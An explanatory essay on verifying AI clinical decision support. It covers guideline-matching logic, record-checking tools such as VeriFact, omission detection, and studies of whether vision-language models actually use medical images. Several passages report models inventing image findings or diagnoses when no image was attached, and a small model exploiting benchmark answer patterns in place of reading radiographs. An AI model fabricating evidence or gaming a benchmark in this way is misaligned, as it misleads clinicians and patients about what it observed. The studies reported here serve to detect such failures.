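Nobody has run VerClin on the woman with the suspected embolism, but two rules based on the enoxaparin label are enough to apply its method by hand. Enoxaparin treatment for a clot triggers the full-dose rule, which excludes patients with creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min or active major bleeding. Enoxaparin treatment for a clot in a patient with creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min triggers the reduced-dose rule, 1 mg/kg once a day, which excludes only patients with active major bleeding.

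Her clearance is 22 mL/min. This entails the first exclusion, so the program discards the full-dose rule even though its trigger is proved. Both halves of the other trigger are entailed, so the reduced-dose rule matches unless the bleeding exclusion stops it. The program stores a time with each claim, so her bleed four months ago neither proves nor disproves that she is bleeding now. Unless someone has recorded that she has no signs of bleeding today, the exclusion is unknown and the reduced-dose rule still matches. The result is 70 mg a day, and comparing it with the proposed 140 mg reveals the error. If the doctor had written "no bleeding" and a nurse had recorded black stools that morning, a possible sign of stomach bleeding, the exclusion's value would be "both" and the rule would stay unresolved until someone established whether she was bleeding.

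Suppose her kidney result isn't back yet. The kidney exclusion on the full-dose rule is then unknown, so that rule still matches. The reduced-dose rule doesn't match, because one condition in its trigger is entailed but the other is unknown, which makes the whole trigger unknown. The program would present the dangerous dose even though it had followed its logic correctly. A more careful author could make "clearance of at least 30 mL/min" part of the full-dose trigger, and then neither rule would match until the result arrived. The patient's safety therefore depends on whether kidney function is written as a trigger or as an exclusion, and in VerClin an LLM makes that choice.

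Her recent bleed matters more for the timing of the first injection. The 2026 embolism guideline supports treatment before a delayed scan only if the bleeding risk is low and the suspected embolism is already fairly severe. If "low bleeding risk" is contradicted, the whole condition is contradicted, whatever the other values are. But "low bleeding risk" is a judgement rather than a lab result, so VerClin keeps the condition as text and asks an LLM to assign it one of the four values. The LLM may use only evidence from the case, and the value goes back to unknown if its answer fails a check on the evidence it quotes. The logic applied afterwards is exact, but its result depends on the LLM's judgement.

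### What VerClin's results show

After the matching, LLMs in the roles of different specialists decide whether each matched guideline really applies. The program keeps a guideline if at least one of them accepts it. It then orders the guidelines by

position = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

where priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), trigger strength runs from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak), and lower totals come first. A critical guideline with a weak trigger scores 3, the same as a medium-priority guideline with a strong one. Finally, GPT-5.2 writes an answer with the accepted guidance in view.

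GPT-5.2 has instructions to include the guidance, but no checker tests its final answer. Fan and colleagues say they don't claim every statement follows from a proof. In the heparin example, the program could match the reduced dose correctly and GPT-5.2 could still write "every 12 hours". To verify a finished plan, a developer would have to add a step that compares it with the matched rules.

Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 plus ordinary retrieval of the five closest guideline passages. VerClin scored 50.44 against 45.71 on the 1,000 cases of HealthBench Hard, and 74.38 against 69.89 on the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional. On a third benchmark, LLMEval-Med, both produced usable answers in 90.52% of 211 cases. Fan and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.2.

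These scores measure the general quality of the answers, not whether a plan agreed with a guideline, so the conclusion's claim that VerClin "enhances guideline adherence" goes beyond what the experiments tested. Fan and colleagues also derived the guideline catalogue from benchmark material, including the grading criteria of the ordinary HealthBench set, rather than from medical societies. They say they excluded the test cases, but they also report separate results for "case-authored" guidance, which suggests that some of the catalogue came from the same cases they were scoring. This might explain why ordinary retrieval helped so much on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.2 alone scored at most 46.92.

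The comparison between VerClin and retrieval should be less affected by this, since both used the same catalogue. But VerClin also had corrections that its developers had built from its failures on the target benchmarks. Without them, its score on HealthBench Professional fell to 69.45, slightly below that of ordinary retrieval. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured "fitted benchmark performance". The largest drop, 8.65 points, came from removing the LLM's judgements on unknown conditions, and no experiment removed the four-valued logic. That logic may well be useful, particularly because a clinician can trace why a guideline matched, but the scores don't show that it improves the answers. Nobody checked whether the extracted rules mean the same as the text they came from.

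### How often plans agree with guidelines

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) ran a test, now mainly of historical interest, using the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain from the MIMIC-IV database. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). The models saw the patient's history and had to request examinations and tests before giving a diagnosis and a treatment. The database's rules forbade sending the data to outside companies, so the researchers tested Llama 2 Chat and two models derived from Llama 2.

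These models diagnosed between 45.5% and 54.9% of the patients correctly. All the guidelines call for a physical examination, but one model requested it for only 63.9% of patients. The model best at ordering laboratory tests left out pancreatic enzymes in over 40% of pancreatitis cases. Among correctly diagnosed patients who needed their appendix removed, Llama 2 Chat recommended the operation for 97.5%, but all the models rarely recommended surgery for a perforated bowel. Hager and colleagues scored a treatment only among patients who had actually received it, so their method could detect undertreatment but would have missed a model that recommended surgery for everyone.

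Newer systems do much better on records from the same database. MIRA, the hospital agent described earlier, diagnosed nearly 88% of its cases correctly, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Odabashian's summary, *MIRA AI Agent in Clinical Care and Hospital Decision Making*, reports that MIRA followed guidelines more often than physicians in several categories, such as intravenous fluids for pancreatitis, and made no dosing errors related to kidney function in the cases evaluated. The cases and tasks differ from those of 2024, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the 2024 results no longer describe what the best systems can do.

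An overall rate of agreement can hide large differences between recommendations. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports drug orders for three of the same four diseases. Adherence was at least 84.9% in every group compared for antibiotics in diverticulitis, but never exceeded 13.2% for nutrition in pancreatitis. When every group scores that low, the criterion may be at fault, perhaps because doctors and models arrange nutrition in some way that the scoring doesn't count as an order.

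Cancer treatment is a harder test. In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet as a tumour board to agree on a plan for each patient. Researchers can compare a model's plan with the board's decision, the guideline, or both.

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, compared the model's recommendations with both sources for 30 patients who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, gastric or colorectal cancer. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the guideline documents, ran each case three times on different days and took the majority answer. This answer agreed fully with the German guideline in 21 of the 30 cases (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 83%. The tumour board's decisions also agreed with the guideline in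 21 of 30 cases.

The model and the board both followed the guideline in 17 of the 30 cases, each followed it alone in four, and neither followed it in five. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that the departures cluster in difficult cases, where the guideline leaves room for judgement. This is plausible, since the model agreed with the guideline in all ten patients with stage I disease and in neither of the two with stage IV. However, if two sources each follow the guideline 70% of the time, both would follow it in about 15 of 30 cases by chance, so 17 is weak evidence of clustering.

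The three runs agreed completely in only 61 of 90 combinations of a case and a guideline, although the input was identical. A plan that passes the check may therefore come out differently if the system is run again. A doctor normally runs a system once, and 14 of the 90 single runs checked against the German guideline departed from it in a major way, with overtreatment and undertreatment equally common.

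Harbrücker and colleagues used the board's decisions as the standard for 65 cases of gastrointestinal stromal tumour. Five specialists rated 76.9% of the plans from OpenAI's o1 and 53.8% of those from DeepSeek-R1 as mostly or completely consistent with the board's decision. Both models had access to the German guideline. The guideline covered 13 of the o1 plans that departed from the board's decision, and only two of those 13 fully aligned with it. An LLM judge from Mistral AI also rated the plans. Its agreement with the specialists was 0.647, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Harbrücker and colleagues call this moderate, meaning that the judge could help sort plans for review but could not replace the specialists. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are now well out of date.

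Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, in a working tumour board, running them on an ordinary notebook computer. Each model was instructed to follow the German guideline but didn't have its text, so any citation came from what it had learned in training. Gemma-3-12b recommended the same first-line treatment as the board for six of 17 patients, and gpt-oss-20b for seven. Board members marked gemma-3-12b's advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings and gpt-oss-20b's in 17%. Yet the board changed one of its plans because gemma-3-12b had pointed out a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up.

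### Does agreement with the guideline mean the plan is right?

All of these percentages count agreement as success. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* does this by design, since each of its cases can be solved using only the text of one guideline. Real patients often don't fit a single guideline so neatly.

A disease may have several guidelines. In *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, Haas, Rinderknecht and colleagues (2026) compared five for penile cancer, a rare disease with little good evidence. They used LLMs to extract 157 recommendations and merge them into 68 points. Only 15 were supported by all five guidelines. The other 53 were divergent, ambiguous or incompletely addressed, so many are probably gaps rather than contradictions. Still, on most of the 68 points, a plan that passes a check against one guideline could fail against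 another, or the other might not address the point, so a report that a plan is "guideline-concordant" means little unless it names the guideline.

A plan should also name the version of the guideline it cites. During the 13 months that Krollmann and colleagues studied, new versions replaced the German guidelines for colorectal and gastric cancer. The old colorectal version dated from January 2019 and the new one from September 2025. The researchers judged each case by the version in force on the day the board met. A retrieval system that holds both versions could accurately cite the old one after it has been replaced, and the plan would still pass a citation check because the passage exists and supports it.

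Guidelines can also conflict within one patient, because most committees write about one disease at a time. The woman with the suspected embolism needs a blood thinner for her lungs, but her stomach would be safer without one. Guidelines on embolism and stomach bleeding could each be right about their own disease, and neither may cover how to balance the two. *Enhancing Predictive Modeling for Respiratory Support with LLM-Driven Guideline Adherence*, a study of patients in intensive care, lists guidelines' poor fit to people with several diseases as a limitation. Palepu and colleagues included such patients in their scenarios and note that the right treatment may require at least one guideline per condition. AMIE can process several guidelines together, but it relies on the model to reconcile them. VerClin also relies on a model, GPT-5.2, for this. Its logic shows that two guidelines match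 the patient, but not which should take priority.

A doctor is sometimes right to depart from a guideline that applies, for example when the patient is too frail for chemotherapy or refuses it. Krollmann and colleagues argue against automatically treating the board's nine departures as mistakes, because the written record may leave out the reason. The same caution applies less strongly to the model's nine departures, because the model had only the file, while the board could have known something about the patient that wasn't in it. In colorectal cancer, the guideline sometimes allows either chemotherapy or observation, so two opposite plans can both follow it.

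Defenders of concordance checks can accept all of this. They think the check has to make sure that nobody departs from a guideline without noticing, not decide whether the plan is right. If a clinician chooses unfractionated heparin for the woman with the recent bleed, the check flags the departure and the clinician writes down the reason, which a colleague can then dispute. The check would also flag the 140 mg dose, but nobody could give a good reason for it. Palepu and colleagues used a version of this approach. After each visit, AMIE and the physicians had to state whether and how they had intentionally departed from a guideline they had selected.

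I think this defence mostly succeeds, but a check that reported every departure would have stopped nine of the 30 tumour-board plans that Krollmann's specialists agreed on. If most of those departures were justified, the specialists would soon learn to type a reason without thinking. Developers could reduce this problem by reporting only departures from strong recommendations, or only those that involve a serious hazard such as a double dose, but the check would then miss some smaller errors. The check also depends on the facts it receives, and an out-of-date kidney result could make it miss even the double dose.

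## How can statements about the patient be checked against the record?

The woman's plan depends on facts such as her kidney result, her weight and her recent bleed, so someone has to compare what the system states about her with her record. Doing this by hand is slow. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared statements with patients' hospital notes, and each judgement took nearly two and a half minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need more than an hour and a half to check an output with 40 statements.

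### How VeriFact labels each statement

VeriFact, built by Chung and colleagues at Stanford University, automates the comparison in three steps. It first splits the text into statements, which are either the original sentences or short claims about one thing each, rewritten by an LLM. It then searches the patient's notes, already split in the same way, for the entries closest to each statement in meaning and wording. Finally, an LLM judge compares the statement with up to 50 of these entries, which can include their dates and the type of note they came from, and assigns a label.

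"Supported" means that the record confirms the whole statement. "Not supported" means that the record contradicts the statement or confirms only part of it. "Not addressed" means that the record doesn't mention the matter.

In one example, VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 claims in a summary as supported. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated the patient for worsening septic shock, because the nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure. The patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube, so a hurried reader could easily have missed the error.

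Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on hospital summaries for 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV database. Each patient had two summaries, one that a clinician wrote at the time and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label became the reference standard. When all three disagreed, additional doctors decided the label. The January 2025 preprint has 13,290 statements, and the final data set, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070.

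### What 93% agreement means for one document

In the preprint, VeriFact's best settings matched the clinicians' standard for 92.7% of the sentences and 88.8% of the short claims in LLM-written summaries. The best figure rose to 93.2% in the version published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). In an output with 40 statements, VeriFact would label about three differently from the clinicians at either of the higher rates, or four or five at 88.8%, and the user wouldn't know which ones.

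Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician, but the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. That figure is for short claims, where VeriFact scored 88.8%. For sentences, clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time and VeriFact scored 92.7%.

The comparison also measures VeriFact against the majority label but the clinicians against each other. Two people who each make occasional mistakes will agree less often than either agrees with the truth. If the clinicians' errors are independent, 88.5% agreement between them implies that each is right about 94% of the time, and 84.7% agreement implies about 92%. By this rough calculation, VeriFact is about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on short claims.

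High agreement is also easier to reach than it seems, because the record supports most statements in an LLM-written summary. If the usual share is close to the example's 27 in 30, a checker that labelled every statement "supported" without opening the record would reach about 90% agreement.

The few unsupported statements matter most, and clinicians rarely agreed about them. Among the short claims in LLM-written summaries that at least one of three clinicians called "not supported", agreement was only 34%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so this figure suggests that most of these claims split the clinicians that way. Agreement is low partly because the selection includes every claim that only one clinician called unsupported. But if the errors had been obvious, all three would often have objected, and agreement would have been much higher.

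The preprint used Llama 3.1 70B for every step, including writing the summaries, so the judge may make the same mistakes as the writer. For the final version, Chung and colleagues also tried judges from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. All of these are open models from 2024 or 2025. A stronger judge might do better, but it would still have to assess claims that doctors disagree on.

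### Splitting can change what gets checked

Splitting text into sentences works badly for human-written notes. In the clinicians' own summaries, 19.8% of the sentences were fragments, vague phrases, questions or instructions, which are neither true nor false. A sentence can also contain several claims but gets only one label. If only half of "She has severe kidney disease and has never had a bleed" is right, the label "not supported" doesn't tell the reader which half to correct.

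Having an LLM rewrite the text as short claims reduced the unusable share to 0.4%, but the LLM can introduce errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. The LLM turned part of this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. When this happens, the judge has to label a claim that the original author never made.

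Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) studied this step on its own in *FactEHR*. They had LLMs split 2,168 clinical notes of four types from three hospital systems into claims, and built 987,266 entailment pairs from the results. Each pair asks whether one text follows from another, for example whether a claim follows from its source note. Quality varied a lot between models. Gemini's claims were highly relevant and correct, while Llama-3 produced fewer claims and was inconsistent.

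Producing too few claims is probably the more dangerous fault, because nobody checks a claim that the splitter drops. If an output wrongly states "no history of bleeding" and the splitter drops that phrase, the share of supported claims goes up. VeriFact splits text with a model from the Llama family, so it may have this problem too.

The record can neither support nor contradict an instruction from decision support, such as "Give enoxaparin 70 mg every 12 hours", because an instruction doesn't describe the patient. A record check can test only the facts behind the instruction, and only if the output states them.

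### Looking up numbers and drugs with a query

Hospitals store laboratory results, vital signs and drug doses in tables, so a program can look them up directly instead of having an LLM read them. Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024) do this in *DOSSIER*. Their program first identifies the medical terms in a claim and matches each to a standard code, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code. An LLM then translates the claim into SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The LLM is given the claim, the codes and the column headings, but never the patient's data, and the hospital's own computer runs the query.

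The database also contains general medical facts. For example, it records that warfarin is a blood thinner, so a query for blood thinners will find a patient's warfarin. Queries can also include times. One example tests whether a patient had at least three low blood pressure readings after the first dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.

The program counts the rows the query returns and compares the count with what the claim requires. For "the patient was given a vasodilator at least twice", it judges the claim true if there are two or more rows and false if there is one. If there are no rows, it answers "not enough information", because someone may have given the drug without recording it. This is sensible but not quite consistent, since a second dose could have gone unrecorded as easily as a first.

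Zhang and colleagues generated 4,250 claims from 20 templates, using the records of 100 intensive-care admissions. With Claude-2 writing the queries, the full program judged 75.1% of the claims correctly, compared with 55.0% without the general medical facts and term matching. Claude-2 dates from 2023, so a current model would probably write better queries.

Even at 75% accuracy, this approach has an advantage over an LLM judge, because a doctor can read the rows it returns from the real record. But an LLM can still write a query that runs without error and answers the wrong question. Fewer than 3% of the queries failed to run, so most of the wrong answers must have come from queries that ran.

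### An old kidney result and a new one

Suppose the woman's record contains two results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Four years ago it was 0.8 mg/dL, which for someone of her age and weight gives a clearance of about 78 mL/min. Today it is 2.7 mg/dL, which gives a clearance of 22 mL/min. The system writes "creatinine clearance is 78 mL/min" and proposes the full dose.

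VeriFact would probably retrieve both results, and the judge should reject the statement because the newer one contradicts it. But Chung and colleagues found that listing the entries with their dates worked no better than listing them by relevance, and they concluded that the judge made little use of time information. The judge might therefore match the statement to the older result, 78, and label it "supported".

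Copied notes make this more likely. If doctors have pasted "normal kidney function" from an old letter into a dozen later notes, those copies could fill a dozen of the 50 places. In the example of the intubated patient, two of the entries given to the judge were nearly identical sentences from nursing notes.

A query for the most recent creatinine would return 2.7 and expose the error, but a query for any clearance above 60 would return the result from four years ago and confirm the statement. The statement contains no date, so the LLM has to infer that "is" means today. Developers could require any claim about the present to match the newest result, and require that result to be recent enough to rely on.

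Laboratories usually store creatinine rather than creatinine clearance, which someone has to calculate from the patient's creatinine, age, weight and sex. A query for "creatinine clearance" might find nothing and return "not enough information", even though today's creatinine is in the table.

### When the record is wrong or silent

All of these checks treat the record as true. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact can still retrieve an older note and count it as support for an error that a clinician has since corrected in a newer one.

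*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often notes are wrong. It compares clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations with the transcripts. All 98 notes differed materially from the transcript, with an average of 10.7 material differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of the differences of any severity were missing facts. Others were errors, or guesses recorded as certainties, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves out much of the conversation, so the 100% figure is not very informative by itself. But Fox and colleagues graded a third of the differences in the first collection as critical.

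Software now writes some of these notes. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The largest group of failures involved allergies and drugs that were missing or wrongly recorded. Two of the three products included invented physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Once a doctor has signed such a note, a later check against the record will label the examination "supported". Fox works for Composo, an AI company, so an independent replication would be useful.

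The record can also be incomplete. If another hospital treated the woman's stomach bleed and never sent a letter, the bleed won't be in her record. "No history of bleeding" should then get the label "not addressed", because a missing entry isn't a negative finding. From that label, the clinician knows to ask her, whereas "not supported" may mean that the output is wrong and needs correcting.

VeriFact is poor at distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". It tended to use "not supported" where the clinicians had chosen "not addressed", and with the settings that Chung and colleagues examined in detail, it never used "not addressed" for a sentence from an LLM-written summary. In the example with 30 claims, it labelled a history of heart muscle disease "not supported" on the grounds that the record didn't mention it.

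Merging the two labels raised agreement for clinicians' own summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. These summaries were harder to check because the clinicians had talked to patients and read notes that the database doesn't contain. A system that interviews patients will have the same problem, since much of what they say won't be in their records yet.

### Finding what the output left out

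The system's original proposal for the woman gave three reasons: the calf, the flight and the effusion. All three are in her record, so VeriFact could label each "supported". The proposal didn't mention her kidneys or her stomach bleed, and VeriFact, like a citation check, can't detect omissions.

Omissions like this are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five invented statements. In another review, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had invented statements.

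Asking an LLM judge whether anything is missing from a note hardly works. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed by one fact and tested whether a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which guessing would do half the time. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Rewording the question and taking votes didn't make the judges usable. Fox and colleagues think judges overlook missing facts because there is no text to examine.

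Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped detect omissions. A program that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions.

A hospital record is much longer than one conversation. Fox and colleagues' lists had about 25 to 33 core facts per consultation, whereas the admissions that Lin and colleagues used averaged 580 sentences each. Most of those sentences don't belong in any summary, so checking a summary for omissions requires deciding which facts matter.

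OmitEHR learns which information belongs in a summary from summaries written by clinicians. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 admissions and had GPT-5-mini mark which sentences in the notes were included in the clinician's summary. They then trained a small model to predict this for new patients. The model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely include, an LLM looks for each in the new summary, and the program lists the missing ones. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 US cents per summary.

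Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 suggestions per summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini was used to judge which facts mattered. Neither clinician confirmed the remaining four or so, which seems tolerable for a list that takes a minute or two to read. However, OmitEHR learns what clinicians usually write down, so it will tend to miss facts that they usually forget to include.

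The facts that belong in a hospital summary may also differ from those that should change a treatment. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, MED-OMIT, which weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated list of diagnoses. This is closer to what decision support needs, but it would probably give the woman's stomach bleed little weight, because the bleed affects how she should be treated, not whether she has a clot.

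For a treatment plan, the guideline or drug label could supply the list of facts to check. For enoxaparin, a program could look up creatinine clearance and active bleeding in the record, whether or not the output mentions them, and report that the plan doesn't account for a clearance of 22. To flag the bleed from four months ago, the program would also need the embolism guideline's condition on bleeding risk.

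## How can one tell whether the system used the image?

The woman's record contains a radiologist's report of a small pleural effusion. A record check would label that finding "supported" whether the system had examined the radiograph or copied the phrase from the report. A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the system used the image either, because the system can often infer the diagnosis from the accompanying text.

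### Correct answers without an image

A model can sometimes answer correctly from the question alone, without using the image. If a benchmark mostly asks "Is pneumonia present?" about patients who have pneumonia, a model can do well by always answering yes. In other cases, the short description of the patient points to the diagnosis, or the model can name the most common disease for someone of that age and sex.

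*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors that seemed to require interpreting an image, both with the original images and with blank placeholders. Without the images, accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 81.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 82.8% to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 88.0% to 79.5% for GPT-5-mini. The models often justified these answers with made-up details. Given a blank instead of an ECG, GPT-5-mini described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and correctly diagnosed complete heart block.

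GPT-4o fell much further, from 83.2% to 55.3%, and Felizzi and colleagues call this the strongest visual grounding of the four. But the drop came largely from GPT-4o refusing to answer, which shows that the model detected the blank but not that it relies on the image when there is one.

### What the mirage study measured

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford asked models 200 questions about images without attaching them. One question, for example, was what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered over 60% of the time without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt, according to an LLM judge. The rate rose for nearly all the models when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The study was a preprint that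 had not yet been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions in a microscopy benchmark correctly with the images and 43.8% without them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, was therefore 71%. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.

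This result sounds worse than it is because the mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest radiograph benchmark, with the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On test questions that were not in its training data, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this by learning patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers are written, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that any model can read radiographs.

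Most of this evidence is therefore about benchmarks. The 60% figure is about models, but it describes what they do when an image is missing, and they might still use an image when they are given one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

Their cleaned benchmarks come closer to testing that. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions when given the images. These questions have up to five options, so random guessing would score at least 20%. A score below chance suggests the text of the remaining questions points to a wrong option, and the model often chooses that option despite the image. Some of the remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have a wrong answer key.

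Newer models differ widely in how often they produce mirages. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 11,700 requests for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin photograph that was never attached. Most requests also stated the patient's age, sex and race. Gemini almost always declined. Claude declined for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type, and GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36. For a 32-year-old Black patient's chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans, in 77 of 100 runs.

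Claude's response also depended on whether the request said "skin mole" or "skin lesion". When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs, but it refused every time the request said "skin lesion". In 62 of the 94 diagnoses, Claude's explanation included a note that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. A hospital program that reads only that field would miss the warning. Vohra's requests stated that one image was attached and required a fixed format, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 60%.

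### How much accuracy should a model lose?

Some studies report larger losses than the mirage study without necessarily contradicting it. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on four-option questions about medical images. Without the images, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 32.9% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 53.9% to 36.5%, losses of 15.8 and 17.4 percentage points. Ma and colleagues emphasise these losses and conclude that both models use the images, and I think they are right. But both models also kept 68% of their accuracy without the images. This mirage score is close to the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues emphasise and found so alarming, so the two studies have similar results.

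It is more informative to subtract the 25% that guessing would achieve. Qwen3-VL-2B was then 23.7 points above chance with the images and 7.9 without them, so the images accounted for about two-thirds of its performance beyond guessing. (Ma and colleagues left their own fine-tuned model out of this test, although they claim in the abstract that it relies on image content.)

A model may lose little accuracy without the images because it is good at using the text. *PathoJev* (2026) presents two models for microscope images of tissue. On one benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 62.1% without the images, and the larger model's fell from 95.1% to 86.2%. They were almost equally accurate with the images, so the larger model is probably better at answering from the question alone. Without the images, the smaller model lost between 6.7 and 35.5 points on seven of eight benchmarks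 and did slightly better on the eighth, which had only 90 questions.

A large drop in accuracy when images are blanked out can also mislead. If training lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% with the real images and from 70% to 40% with blank ones, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points even though the model has become worse. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) therefore counts a larger gap as meaningful only if accuracy on the original images is preserved.

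The size of the loss also depends on what replaces the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, on 400 medical questions. It scored 56.5% with the real images, 43.5% with grey images, 43.8% with images cut into squares and shuffled, and 34.5% with no image. The loss was therefore 13 points when grey images replaced the real ones, but 22 points when the images were removed.

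These net losses also understate how many individual answers changed. Zafar and colleagues report that 14.0% of the answers were wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one. Given the totals, about 27% must have been right with the real image but wrong with the shuffled one, so shuffling changed whether the answer was correct in roughly two-fifths of the questions.

In another test, they replaced each image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The contrast may be partly an artefact. The new image's answer could be to a different question, so the original answer might still be true of the new image. In the image pairs they built for training, the similarity score reached its maximum of 1.00, which suggests that some replacements were near-copies of the original.

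### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing replacement images according to whether they showed the finding being asked about. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five systems received the radiograph and the question, two received only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, received only the radiograph. In 452 questions, the finding was always present and a radiologist had marked its position. In another 1,400, the finding was present in 650 and absent in 750. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the radiograph correctly.

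For the first two groups, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and swapped the radiograph twice. If the original showed an effusion, the same-label swap replaced it with another patient's radiograph that also showed one, and the opposite-label swap replaced it with a radiograph that didn't. They then calculated three rates from the questions that a system had originally answered correctly:

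- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that changed after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR).

For Qwen3-VL-32B, the premium is 48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 22.7. The part in brackets is how often the system changed its answer when the image changed but the correct answer didn't. A perfect reader would score 100, while a system that ignored the image or changed its answers at random would score 0.

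| System | Receives | UAR | OFR | SSP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | image | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | both | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |
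| MedGemma-27B-text | question | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |

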